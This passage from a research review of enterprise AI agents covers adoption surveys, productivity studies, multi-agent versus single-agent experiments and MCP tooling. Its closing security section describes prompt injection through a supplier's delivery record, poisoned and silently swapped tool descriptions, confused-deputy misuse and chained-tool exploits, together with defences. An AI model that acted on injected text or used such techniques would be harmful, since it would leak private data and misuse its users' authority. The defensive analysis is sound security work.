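The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Newer models can work unattended for much longer, as Anthropic's 28.7-hour Fermat run showed, so the ten-step figure is probably out of date. Step counts have also become less informative, because an agent could take hundreds of steps overnight to reconcile the retailer's ledger and still wait for a clerk's approval before paying anyone.

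The preference for restricted agents seems to have lasted longer. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about agents in software engineering and rated their practices on a six-level maturity scale. Everything in production fell within levels 1 to 3, although four companies had more advanced experiments. Recurring obstacles were giving agents the right context, getting good performance on a company's own material, keeping data confidential, and approving a system whose output varies between runs. The study can show that these obstacles persisted, but 12 companies are too few to show how common they were.

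Larger surveys come mostly from companies that sell AI services, and their findings conflict on how much organisations let agents do alone. TCS, an IT services company, surveyed 1,333 senior leaders in 25 countries and found that only 10% of enterprises let agents carry out decisions without human approval, according to Gadgets Magazine's *Executives like AI's productivity boost, but few trust it to act* (2026). In a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by the consultancy EY and the research firm Oxford Economics, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026).

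Differences in wording could explain much of this gap. If an agent decides which supplier to use and a manager signs the order, the company could count towards EY's 41% but not towards TCS's 10%. EY also reported that only 6% of organisations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. As a consultancy, EY has an interest in publicising a shortage of controls.

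Between April and June 2026, IBM, which sells AI software, surveyed 1,667 executives responsible for AI. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that 48% said agents acted across workflows and 75% said governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. Agents may be spreading while companies keep restricting them.

### How many companies use agents

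Official statistics cover AI use in general better than agents. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35% of businesses with at least 10 employees used AI in June 2026, and 10% of those used it extensively. Its list of technologies includes language models, image processing and robotics, but has no category for agents.

An earlier UK government survey, DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, did ask about agents. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025, when MCP was a few months old. According to Aktagon's summary, *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026), 16% of businesses used AI and 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses.

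The consultancy McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI and runs an annual global survey in which people answer for their own organisations. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at companies with over $1 billion in revenue said their companies were "scaling" agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. About 20% of all respondents said operating costs, including tokens, had limited their use of AI, so the costs that the interviewed teams dismissed in 2025 constrained some companies a year later.

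Estimates of agent adoption differ widely even within one industry. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* reports that in the University of Cambridge's 2026 survey of the sector, about 21% of firms had taken agents beyond the pilot stage and over half were experimenting with them. According to CIO Dive, the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes secure computing, reported in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents. The two results could be fairly close if many of the alliance's respondents counted a pilot as a deployment.

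The word "agent" is another source of disagreement. Pan and colleagues let respondents decide whether they would call their system an agent or assistant. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) asked people who said they built software engineering agents to describe them, and excluded 9 of 89 responses because the descriptions did not support the claim. Most surveys of executives have no comparable check. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 53% of industry respondents spent less than $100,000 a year on AI and still reported high maturity in generative and agentic AI.

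Questions about AI in general are equally sensitive to wording. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared estimates of US adoption in late 2025 that ranged from 18% to 78%. The lower figure is the share of firms that use AI in a Census Bureau survey. The higher one is the share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI, which gives large employers more weight. The Census Bureau had also just changed its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in any business function. According to TechInformed, adoption had been about 10% under the old wording, and the bureau had to start a new series.

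### Executives, developers and other staff

Most surveys of savings cover all AI tools, including chatbots, so they don't isolate what agents contribute. The answers also depend on whom researchers ask.

Developers report the largest gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. European Central Bank research, described in Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026), found that 52% of euro area workers used AI in 2026 and that users saved a median of three hours a week.

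In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. This is one of the stronger surveys, because central banks ran most of the panels and recruited executives by telephone from random samples of firms. But it ended in January 2026, so it mostly reflects older models.

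The workers' and executives' answers conflict less than they appear to. *AI use reaches a majority of workers in Europe*, from Human Progress, reproduces a European Central Bank calculation that treats three hours saved as 7.7% of a user's working time. Only 48.8% of workers saved time with AI, so the saving across the whole workforce is 0.488 × 7.7%, or about 3.8%. Some of that time will not become extra output, because workers may spend it on less productive activities or their employer may have no use for the capacity. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about sales per employee, which also changes with demand, so an executive could easily miss a change of a few per cent.

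The same gap appears in McKinsey's survey, where 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it. The second figure had barely changed in a year, even as large companies expanded their use of agents. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 750 executives, also found that perceived productivity gains exceeded measured ones. The researchers think revenue is probably lagging, but executives may also be overestimating the gains.

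Managers and staff also disagree about how AI affects their own work. Bosses say AI has shortened their working day, but most ordinary workers don't (Cawley, 2026, *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day*). Executives in the four-country survey expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, whereas employees expected employment to rise by 0.5%. Managers' forecasts deserve some caution, since about twice as many respondents in McKinsey's previous survey predicted AI-related job losses as later reported them.

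### Why people overestimate the time they save

Like Pinterest's estimate, a speed estimate can include time saved on tasks that nobody would have done without AI. METR therefore also asked respondents about the value of their work. The median reported gain was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question.

Even the lower estimates may be too high. Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiastic users may have been more willing to answer a long survey about AI.

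People also misjudge how long they spent on work they have just finished. In METR's early 2025 experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the 2026 survey. They may have corrected for a real bias, or the earlier result may have made them too pessimistic about newer tools.

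## What controlled experiments show about efficiency

Controlled experiments measure the same kind of task done in two ways, so researchers don't have to rely on people's impressions of how much time they saved. Most experiments on orchestration compare one agent with a team of agents. A few test how well agents use MCP tools, and others time software developers working with and without AI.

### One agent against a team

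Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), who work mainly at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the broadest comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 configurations, each combining a model, a way of organising agents and a set of tasks. Google's January 2026 summary, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), covers an earlier version with 180 configurations. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

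Kim and colleagues compared five arrangements, with the same prompts and tools:

- One agent works alone.
- Three independent agents work in parallel, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- An orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds and combines their results.
- Three peers debate for three rounds.
- In a hybrid, an orchestrator directs subagents that can also message each other.

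The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released in 2025. The table shows average success rates across models.

| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (orchestrator) | 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | 35% (peers) | 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks, such as email and calendars | 63% | 66% (peers) | 56% (independent) |
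| Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (orchestrator) |

Adding agents lowered performance by 0.3% on average across all tasks and team designs. The often-quoted 80.8% gain came in financial analysis, where performance rose from 35% to 63%. The largest loss, 70%, came in Minecraft, where performance fell from 57% to 17%.

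Financial analysis splits into independent parts. One subagent can read a company's regulatory filings while a second looks at the news and a third at its operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. A single agent working through these sources in turn tended to run out of room before covering them all.

Crafting is different because each step needs the result of the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall, in three turns. In a team, one agent's job was to research the recipe, although looking it up is instantaneous, and another's was to check an inventory that all of them could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, while the other two used tokens on messages that were shortened versions of what they knew.

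The furniture retailer could check 300 unrelated invoices faster with three subagents than with one. In the dispute over invoice 4471, though, the email to the supplier depends on the delivery record, so a second agent would mostly wait for the first.

Kim and colleagues matched the average number of reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per attempt, so that teams could not win simply by reasoning more. The limits on passes through the agent loop were less equal. A single agent was allowed 10, whereas three subagents with three passes in each of five rounds could make 45. In practice, a single agent took about 7 turns and an orchestrator's team about 28. The teams' gain in financial analysis may therefore come partly from doing more work. Their losses elsewhere are harder to attribute to the unequal limits, because the teams took more turns and still did worse.

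### When a single agent is already good

Kim and colleagues concluded from these results that, as a rule of thumb, adding agents is unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would do better or worse than a single agent in 15 of 16 cases on the two software benchmarks.

The threshold of 45 is much less certain than it looks. Each of those 16 cases covered only 20 tasks, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The threshold is also a ratio of two estimated effects, and one of them, the direct effect of adding agents, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle" in the abstract of the journal version.

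A simple model from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for comparing teams with single agents fairly, shows why a ceiling of some kind is plausible. Suppose that in each round of discussion, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the agents starts out right, that share changes by

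(1 − p)a − pb,

which is negative whenever p is above a ÷ (a + b). With a = 30% and b = 10%, the threshold is 75%. Agents that are right 50% of the time gain 10 points from the first round, while agents that are right 85% of the time lose 4, because more of them have a correct answer to abandon. The model treats a and b as fixed, although in a real debate they probably depend on how many peers agree.

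### What "17.2 times" measures

The most quoted numbers from the scaling study are about error amplification. VentureBeat's *Research shows more agents isn't a reliable path to better enterprise AI* reported that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, and that an orchestrator limited this to 4.4 times. A reader could easily take the first figure to mean that a team of independent agents gets 17 times as many tasks wrong.

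That cannot be true, because a single agent already failed on 53.4% of tasks. Even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often (1 ÷ 0.534).

One of the two measures Kim and colleagues define is the task-level factor, which is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. On average, independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and the single agent on 53.4%, so the factor calculated from these averages is 0.630 ÷ 0.534 = 1.18. Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

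The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are for the trace-level factor, which uses the tokens in agents' traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. It is closer to a measure of wasted effort than of wrong answers. It also did little to help predict success, since its direct effect was not statistically significant once Kim and colleagues accounted for the team's other features. The task-level factor is more useful for companies that want to know how often a team will be wrong, and token counts can be used directly to assess cost.

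The study supports a more modest claim, that checking reduces factual errors. In teams where an orchestrator or peers reviewed each other's work, these errors fell by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% in financial analysis, where numbers are easy to compare. Among independent agents, errors rose by 4.6%.

### Reliability over a long chain of steps

Errors compound in any long task, as they would have over the 60 statements of the Fermat proof without Lean. If a task has 20 steps, each step has a 95% chance of being right, and all of them have to be right, the chance of success is

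0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

Now add a checker that catches four errors in five, and suppose the agent then fixes every error the checker catches. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of success rises to

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%.

The benefit of checking depends heavily on how many errors it removes. Kim and colleagues measured an average reduction of 22.7% for factual errors. If checking removed only that share of all errors, the error rate per step would be about 3.9%, and the agent would have about a 45% chance of completing a 20-step task correctly. To complete 90% of such tasks correctly, it would need to get about 99.5% of steps right.

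Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if errors at different steps are independent. Agents' errors often cluster. If the retailer's orchestrator misidentifies the disputed invoice, all its later steps will probably be wrong, but if it identifies the right one, most of them may be easy. For the same average error rate, clustering makes complete success more likely. In the extreme case, where each task's steps are either all right or all wrong, 95% of the tasks succeed.

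Clustering makes checkers less reliable, though, because a checker that runs on the same model and reads the same documents may repeat the agent's misunderstanding and approve all 20 steps. A catch rate measured on obvious mistakes would then be far too high. The calculation also assumes that the checker never rejects correct work and that no later step can repair an earlier one. The second assumption fails when an agent notices a failed search and tries another keyword, so the agent can do better than calculated.

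### Extra agents or extra computing?

As with Anthropic's research system, it matters whether one agent using the same number of tokens would have done as well as the team.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies. In 123 comparisons, a team of agents had beaten a single attempt by one model. In 53 of these, the team's lead disappeared against one model that answered several times, usually with a vote among the answers. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average against repeated attempts or equal budgets.

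In one of the nine studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. But a simple majority vote over the five agents' first answers, before any of them had read the others', reached 74.7%, so the debate itself lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that require combining several facts. With equal budgets of thinking tokens, a single agent matched or beat five multi-agent designs on two datasets and with three model families. This did not hold when the single agent became bad enough at using its context, the text a model can take into account at once.

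In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that agent teams designed automatically by software consistently did worse than a single model that answered each question several times, and cost up to ten times as much. Teams designed by experts did better than the automatically designed ones.

Voting suits questions with one short answer, but the retailer cannot take a majority vote over five different emails to a supplier. For tasks like that, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing a team of agents with the next simplest design, in which a final model call picks one of several independent drafts or combines them.

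Discussion also has a theoretical limit, because agents that all have the same evidence can't give each other information about the answer that isn't already in it. Discussion can then help only by applying more computing to that evidence. Separate agents have a clearer purpose when they have different evidence. For example, only the supplier can see the driver's record, so the retailer's orchestrator and the supplier's agent are both needed, even if a single agent would be more efficient.

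### Later tests with newer models and new tasks

Kim and colleagues repeated their web research test with three models outside the original set. GPT-5.2 answered 45% of questions correctly alone and 48% with its best team. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50% with its best team, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. The smaller gain for the stronger single agent fits the idea of a ceiling. But choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results somewhat exaggerates the gains. The study's formula also wrongly predicted that the hybrid would do best for all three models.

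*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, October 2026) reports a more demanding test. The preregistered study ran about 7,950 conversations in which a language model played the customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. It compared a single agent with a team built from the same model. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent was the only one with tools, and a third agent advised on company policy.

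The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed basic checks, and tied in the other. On average, it scored 28 points lower in the main analysis. In two of the combinations, the single agent scored well below 45%, so a team should have helped according to the rule of thumb, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

Much of the loss came from a cap that Yang and Shi put on the team's output, set at four times the tokens of a fairly long single-agent conversation. The team reached the cap in about a third of conversations, and these conversations accounted for roughly three-quarters of the average loss. When Yang and Shi removed the cap in three combinations, the team at best matched the single agent, in one case using 5.5 times as many tokens.

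A more important flaw is that the orchestrator never saw the tools' input schemas, so it ordered changes without knowing what the database agent could do. The database agent carried out only about 25% of those orders exactly as written. Yang and Shi had promised to fix such a fault and rerun the experiment, but they tried the fix on only a few tasks, where the share rose to 72%. They disclose all this clearly. The models were also small or inexpensive, and with a different simulated customer, the agent team won one combination by 10 points. The experiment is good evidence against copying this design, but weaker evidence against agent teams that share tool descriptions.

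*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included newer and stronger models. It tested agents on 166 work tasks, such as surveying research papers and preparing a presentation, that required MCP tools. Each model did the tasks once alone and once with the option of delegating to subagents. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, delegation raised the cost and lowered both success rates and efficiency. With delegation, most of the six open models succeeded more often and needed fewer sequential steps, but at a higher cost.

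Only Kimi K3 improved on success, efficiency and cost together. The test used Kimi-Code, a programming agent from the same developer, which may have helped the model. Even so, the experiment shows that a stronger model does not necessarily make delegation worthwhile. The gains came from keeping bulky search results out of the main agent's context and from subagents that actually worked in parallel. When a main agent delegated work it could easily have done itself, the subagents only increased the cost.

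Experiments on programming show similar results. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested a strong agent on machine-learning tasks, then added background subagents, three parallel runs, or messages between those runs. None of these additions significantly improved on the basic agent's results. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes experiments in which the best programming agents lost nearly half their capability when they had to share work in pairs.

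Teams did help under certain conditions in two other experiments. One condition is that the task does not fit into a single agent's context. In a simulation called *OrchBench* (2026), the team's advantage in quality shrank from 0.302 to 0.007 as the context limit grew from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Even with the larger limit, teams did much better on problems with 100 subtasks, where the single agent had to summarise its notes 240 times on average, but they did worse on smaller problems. As models with larger contexts become common, fewer tasks will be too long for one agent.

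The other condition is automatic checking, which also helped Anthropic's agents formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents in *WybeCoder* (2026) write programs and prove them correct. With GPT-5, a team of agents that split proofs into smaller goals made good use of additional model calls up to about 1,200, whereas agents that worked step by step did better to start afresh after about 22.

### How many more tokens a team may use

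Suppose a wrong answer is worthless but harmless, and a company wants to spend as little as possible per correct answer. If one agent succeeds with probability P₁ and a team with probability P₂, the team's correct answers cost more once it uses over P₂ ÷ P₁ times as many tokens as the single agent. This limit is 0.631 ÷ 0.349, or about 1.8 times, in financial analysis and about 1.1 times in web research.

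Real teams use more tokens than that. Across the scaling study, a team led by an orchestrator had almost exactly the same success rate as a single agent but about a third as many successes per token, which implies that it used about three times as many tokens. If that ratio also held in financial analysis, where the gain was largest, the team would use about 1.7 times as many tokens per correct answer as a single agent.

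Cost per correct answer is the wrong test when answers are valuable, because the company also cares about the tasks that the cheaper system gets wrong. Let V be the value of a correct answer and C the cost of one attempt by a single agent. A team that uses k times as many tokens is worth its cost as long as

k < 1 + (P₂ − P₁) × V ÷ C.

If a correct financial analysis is worth $30 and a single attempt costs 50 cents, the team can use up to about 18 times as many tokens. With the same values, the limit for web research is 2.7 times. On any task where the team does no better, it can use no more tokens than the single attempt. A company that loses money when it acts on a wrong answer can add that loss to V, the value of a correct answer.

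By this reasoning, Anthropic's research system, which used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, could easily be worth using for a valuable question that splits well into parts, but not for a routine customer query. Yang and Shi calculated actual prices and found that the team of agents cost 1.4 to 3.1 times as much as the single agent. The single agent was both cheaper and more accurate in 11 of 12 cases.

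The company should also consider spending the extra tokens on more attempts by one agent. If each attempt at a financial analysis has a 35% chance of success, three independent attempts would produce at least one correct answer 72% of the time, compared with 63% for the team. But an agent that does not know the right method will probably fail all three times, and someone still has to recognise a correct answer. Repeated attempts are therefore a strong and simple alternative when the company has a reliable way to test the answers.

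### What tool descriptions cost

When an agent is connected to tools, their descriptions take up part of the model's context. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026) reports an example from an April 2026 talk by Soria Parra, MCP's co-creator. In Claude Code, descriptions of MCP tools had taken up 44,000 tokens of a 200,000-token context, or 22%, before the user had asked for anything.

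An agent rereads its input on every pass, so this comes to 880,000 input tokens over 20 passes. Even where providers charge less for repeated text, the descriptions leave less room for the work.

Claude Code now searches for tools on demand, and Soria Parra said this had reduced the share to "essentially zero". In a typical design, the application gives the model one search tool instead of the full list. To look up an invoice, for example, the model searches for a tool that can do it, and the application adds only the matching descriptions to the model's context.

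Soria Parra blamed the earlier waste on applications that load every tool at once, not on the protocol. This is largely fair, since MCP does not require an application to show the model its full list of tools, and a hand-written connector would also need a description. But MCP makes it easy to add servers, so users are more likely to end up with hundreds of tools. The 22% figure comes from one product, and Soria Parra gave no figure for whether agents completed more tasks after the change.

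Searching has its own risk, because the model cannot use a tool that the search misses. Similar tools are a related problem. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that one agent with a library of skills, which are packaged methods for particular jobs, could come close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens. As the library grew, however, the agent chose the right skill less often, mainly because more of the skills resembled each other. Grouping the skills helped. The retailer would probably have more trouble with five tools that all fetch some kind of invoice than with 50 that are clearly different.

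### When the tools change

An agent can stop working because someone has altered a server it uses. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,869 publicly hosted MCP servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They also examined 9,273 past versions of 515 servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. Many of these servers are probably hobby projects, so a company that pays for a supported server should see fewer failures.

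The researchers then built a test from 123 working servers with 1,272 tools. They had a language model rewrite the servers' code to imitate real updates, such as adding a tool, changing a parameter or rewording a description. Twelve models attempted 201 tasks with both the original and the altered servers. With the altered servers, GPT-5.4's task-completion score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%.

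These models read the current tool descriptions each time, so they carried over no habits from earlier versions. Planning and reasoning errors increased by about a third with the altered tool sets. New and modified tools hurt performance most, while removing redundant tools or parameters made almost no difference. This suggests that the altered tool sets were simply harder to use.

Task selection may also explain part of the fall. Liu and colleagues wrote the tasks for the original servers and discarded those that agents could not solve there, so some decline was likely after almost any change. The result is still a good reason for the retailer to rerun its tests whenever a supplier updates a server. Agents with added steps for planning, memory and reviewing their own work coped better with the changes.

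### Trials with working developers

None of these benchmarks includes the time people spend giving instructions and checking results. Trials with software developers include this time, but they test AI tools in general.

The best-known controlled experiment is METR's randomised trial of early 2025, which is now mainly of historical interest. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, which usually meant the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

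The study randomised individual tasks, so it provides strong evidence about those developers and tools. It provides little evidence about people working on unfamiliar projects and none about agents that can work alone for hours.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and reported on it in February 2026. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both margins of error include no effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

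METR considered the new data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and the true gain was likely larger. This problem will get worse for similar trials as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

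Studies inside companies are larger but measure output less directly. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combined three randomised trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with access to an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%. The assistant suggested code as they typed, so it was not an agent.

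Sarkar (2025), in *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking*, found that companies already using Cursor accepted 39% more code changes per week after its agent became the default, relative to the trend at companies that did not use Cursor. The study was not a randomised trial, and developers may have split the same work into more changes. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. Output rose sharply at first, but the gain soon faded, while the code remained more complex and produced more automatic warnings. Counting accepted changes in only the first few weeks would have missed most of these problems with code quality.

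None of these trials or benchmarks isolates the effect of adopting a standard protocol. That would require giving the same agent the same tools, once through MCP and once through custom connectors, and comparing results, token use and engineers' hours. In MS-Eval, both the single agents and the teams used MCP. MCPEvol-Bench shows that agents do worse when MCP servers change, but a custom connector might have stopped working after the same update. There is even less evidence on A2A. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven programming agents, reports that production systems direct their subagents with internal code rather than a standard protocol. The claim that shared protocols save engineering work therefore still depends on counting connectors and on what companies report.

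## What security tests and reviews of connected agents found

An agent's model bases its choices on the tool descriptions in its context and on whatever its tools return, so anyone who can add text to that context may be able to influence what the agent does.

The risk is greatest when one agent reads text from outsiders, has access to private data, and can send messages or change records. While working on invoice 4471, the furniture retailer's orchestrator reads a delivery record from the supplier's agent, can query a ledger that contains every other supplier's prices, and can send email. If a criminal had added a sentence meant for AI models to the delivery record, the orchestrator's model could take it for an instruction, fetch the other suppliers' prices, and email them to the criminal. The ledger server and the mail server would both have worked correctly, because each received a well-formed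 request with a valid access token.

*Mind Your Server* (2025) describes an agent in this position as a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. Once a first prompt has triggered a tool, later calls may run without anyone seeing them. The attack in the example also crosses protocols, since the text arrives over A2A and causes harm over MCP. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) quotes a warning from Mohiuddin's Internet-Draft that defences designed for each protocol separately do not stop attacks that cross between them.

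Private data can also leak without an attacker. *MCPHunt* (2026) gives agents legitimate tasks and eight MCP servers, plants fake secrets in their files, and tracks whether the agents copy any from one server to another. For example, the retailer's orchestrator might paste a ledger extract containing a bank account number into its email to the supplier. Reading the extract and sending an email are each harmless on their own, so a check applied to each call separately could pass both.

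### Five weaknesses and how to repair them

In prompt injection, a model wrongly treats text it reads as an instruction. This is possible because models receive instructions and data in the same form. The text can be in a document or in a tool's description, which the model reads even if it never calls the tool. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes a case in which researchers connected a malicious server to an application that also used a trusted MCP server for WhatsApp. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the application to expose the user's messages. An injected instruction can affect anything the agent's tools can reach. Filters catch some of these instructions, but a deployer should also limit what the rest can do, for instance by letting the orchestrator email only the supplier's known address unless a clerk approves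 another.

A tool can also change after a user has approved it. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the second use. This attack works when an application asks for approval only once and never checks whether the description has changed. The application can store a fingerprint of each tool's description and input schema, and ask for approval again when either changes. A fingerprint does not detect new code behind an unchanged description, so the company also needs to restrict what the server can access.

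Access tokens are a security risk when they grant too much access or last too long. According to the NSA, users of GitHub's MCP server gave it blanket access to act for them, so a compromised tool could read private code and publish it in a public project. Anyone who steals such a token from a log or settings file can do the same until it expires or somebody revokes it. The fix is to issue tokens with narrow permissions and short lifetimes, but the NSA notes that the core MCP specification does not require any particular lifetime.

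A related problem arises when a server has more permissions than the person using it. Suppose the retailer's ledger server logs in to the accounting system with a single administrator account. A clerk who is only allowed to read invoices could then post a credit through the agent, and the accounting system would record that the administrator posted it. To prevent this, the server has to check the clerk's permissions on every call or get a separate token for that clerk from the accounting system.

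A server that a user installs locally runs under that user's identity and can often read the same files. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) surveyed 127 installation guides and found that 73% gave instructions to run code directly from a GitHub address without checking it for tampering. A malicious server could then read or alter almost anything the user can. A company can instead keep reviewed copies of approved servers, keep them at fixed versions, and run each one in a sandbox, a restricted environment with access only to what it needs. The NSA still recommends local servers for private data because less of it leaves the organisation.

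### What scans of public servers found

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, collected 28,715 candidate servers from two security search engines, contacted each one, and confirmed 7,973 as live MCP servers reachable over the public internet. In a manual check of 100 of these, only one was not a real MCP server. Of the confirmed servers, 40.55% required no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

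Leaving a server open can be reasonable when it has little to protect, as with public weather data. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one, which a company had intended for internal use, let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records.

The researchers then tested the login process on 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each. This result can't be generalized to all OAuth servers, because the 119 were only 5% of those in the scan and excluded 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which are probably better protected.

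For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) sent test requests to live servers in July 2026. Padilla confirmed 640 servers, tested 414 of them, and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, so at most 16% of the tested servers had one. Padilla also reports that 91.8% lacked OAuth and at one point calls these servers unauthenticated, but they include servers that require a fixed token or key. In the only round of scanning that counted servers with no credential check, 106 of 464 (23%) had none.

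Between two rounds three days apart, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared, so many were probably temporary experiments. Neither scan could detect servers inside company networks. These percentages describe what is exposed on the public internet and are a poor estimate of the risk in an average company's deployment.

Other researchers scan source code instead of live servers. A Queen's University analysis of 1,899 open-source servers, cited by VentureBeat, found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning, meaning tools altered to mislead the model, in 5.5%. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. Their scanner, SCAN-MCP, produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws. Several reports can concern the same defect, and Zha and colleagues warn against using the total to measure how common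 vulnerabilities are.

To find out how many reports were correct, they ran five scanners on the same 100 servers and tried to reproduce each reported flaw in an isolated environment:

| Scanner | Flaws reported | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 17% |
| A language model without other checks | 126 | 64 | 49% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 191 | 70 | 63% |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 81% |
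| mcp-scanner (Cisco) | 2 | 0 | 100% |

Zha and colleagues built the winning scanner, and some of its unconfirmed reports may be real flaws that they could not test without a login or an outside service. Cisco's scanner ran in a mode that only checks whether a tool's code matches its description. SCAN-MCP missed 43 confirmed flaws in single tools that AI-Infra-Guard found, so a scanner's low rate of false alarms does not show that a server is safe.

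Nineteen of the confirmed flaws, across nine servers, required combining tools. For example, one tool might refuse a dangerous command when given it directly, but run the same command from a file that another tool had written. When the researchers used only the last tool in each chain, none of the 19 attacks worked. A review that approves tools one at a time would miss such flaws.

Scanners may do even worse against deliberately malicious servers. Help Net Security's *When trusted AI connections turn hostile* describes an experiment in which researchers generated 120 such servers, and one of two open-source scanners detected only four.

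### Where the 78.3% figure comes from

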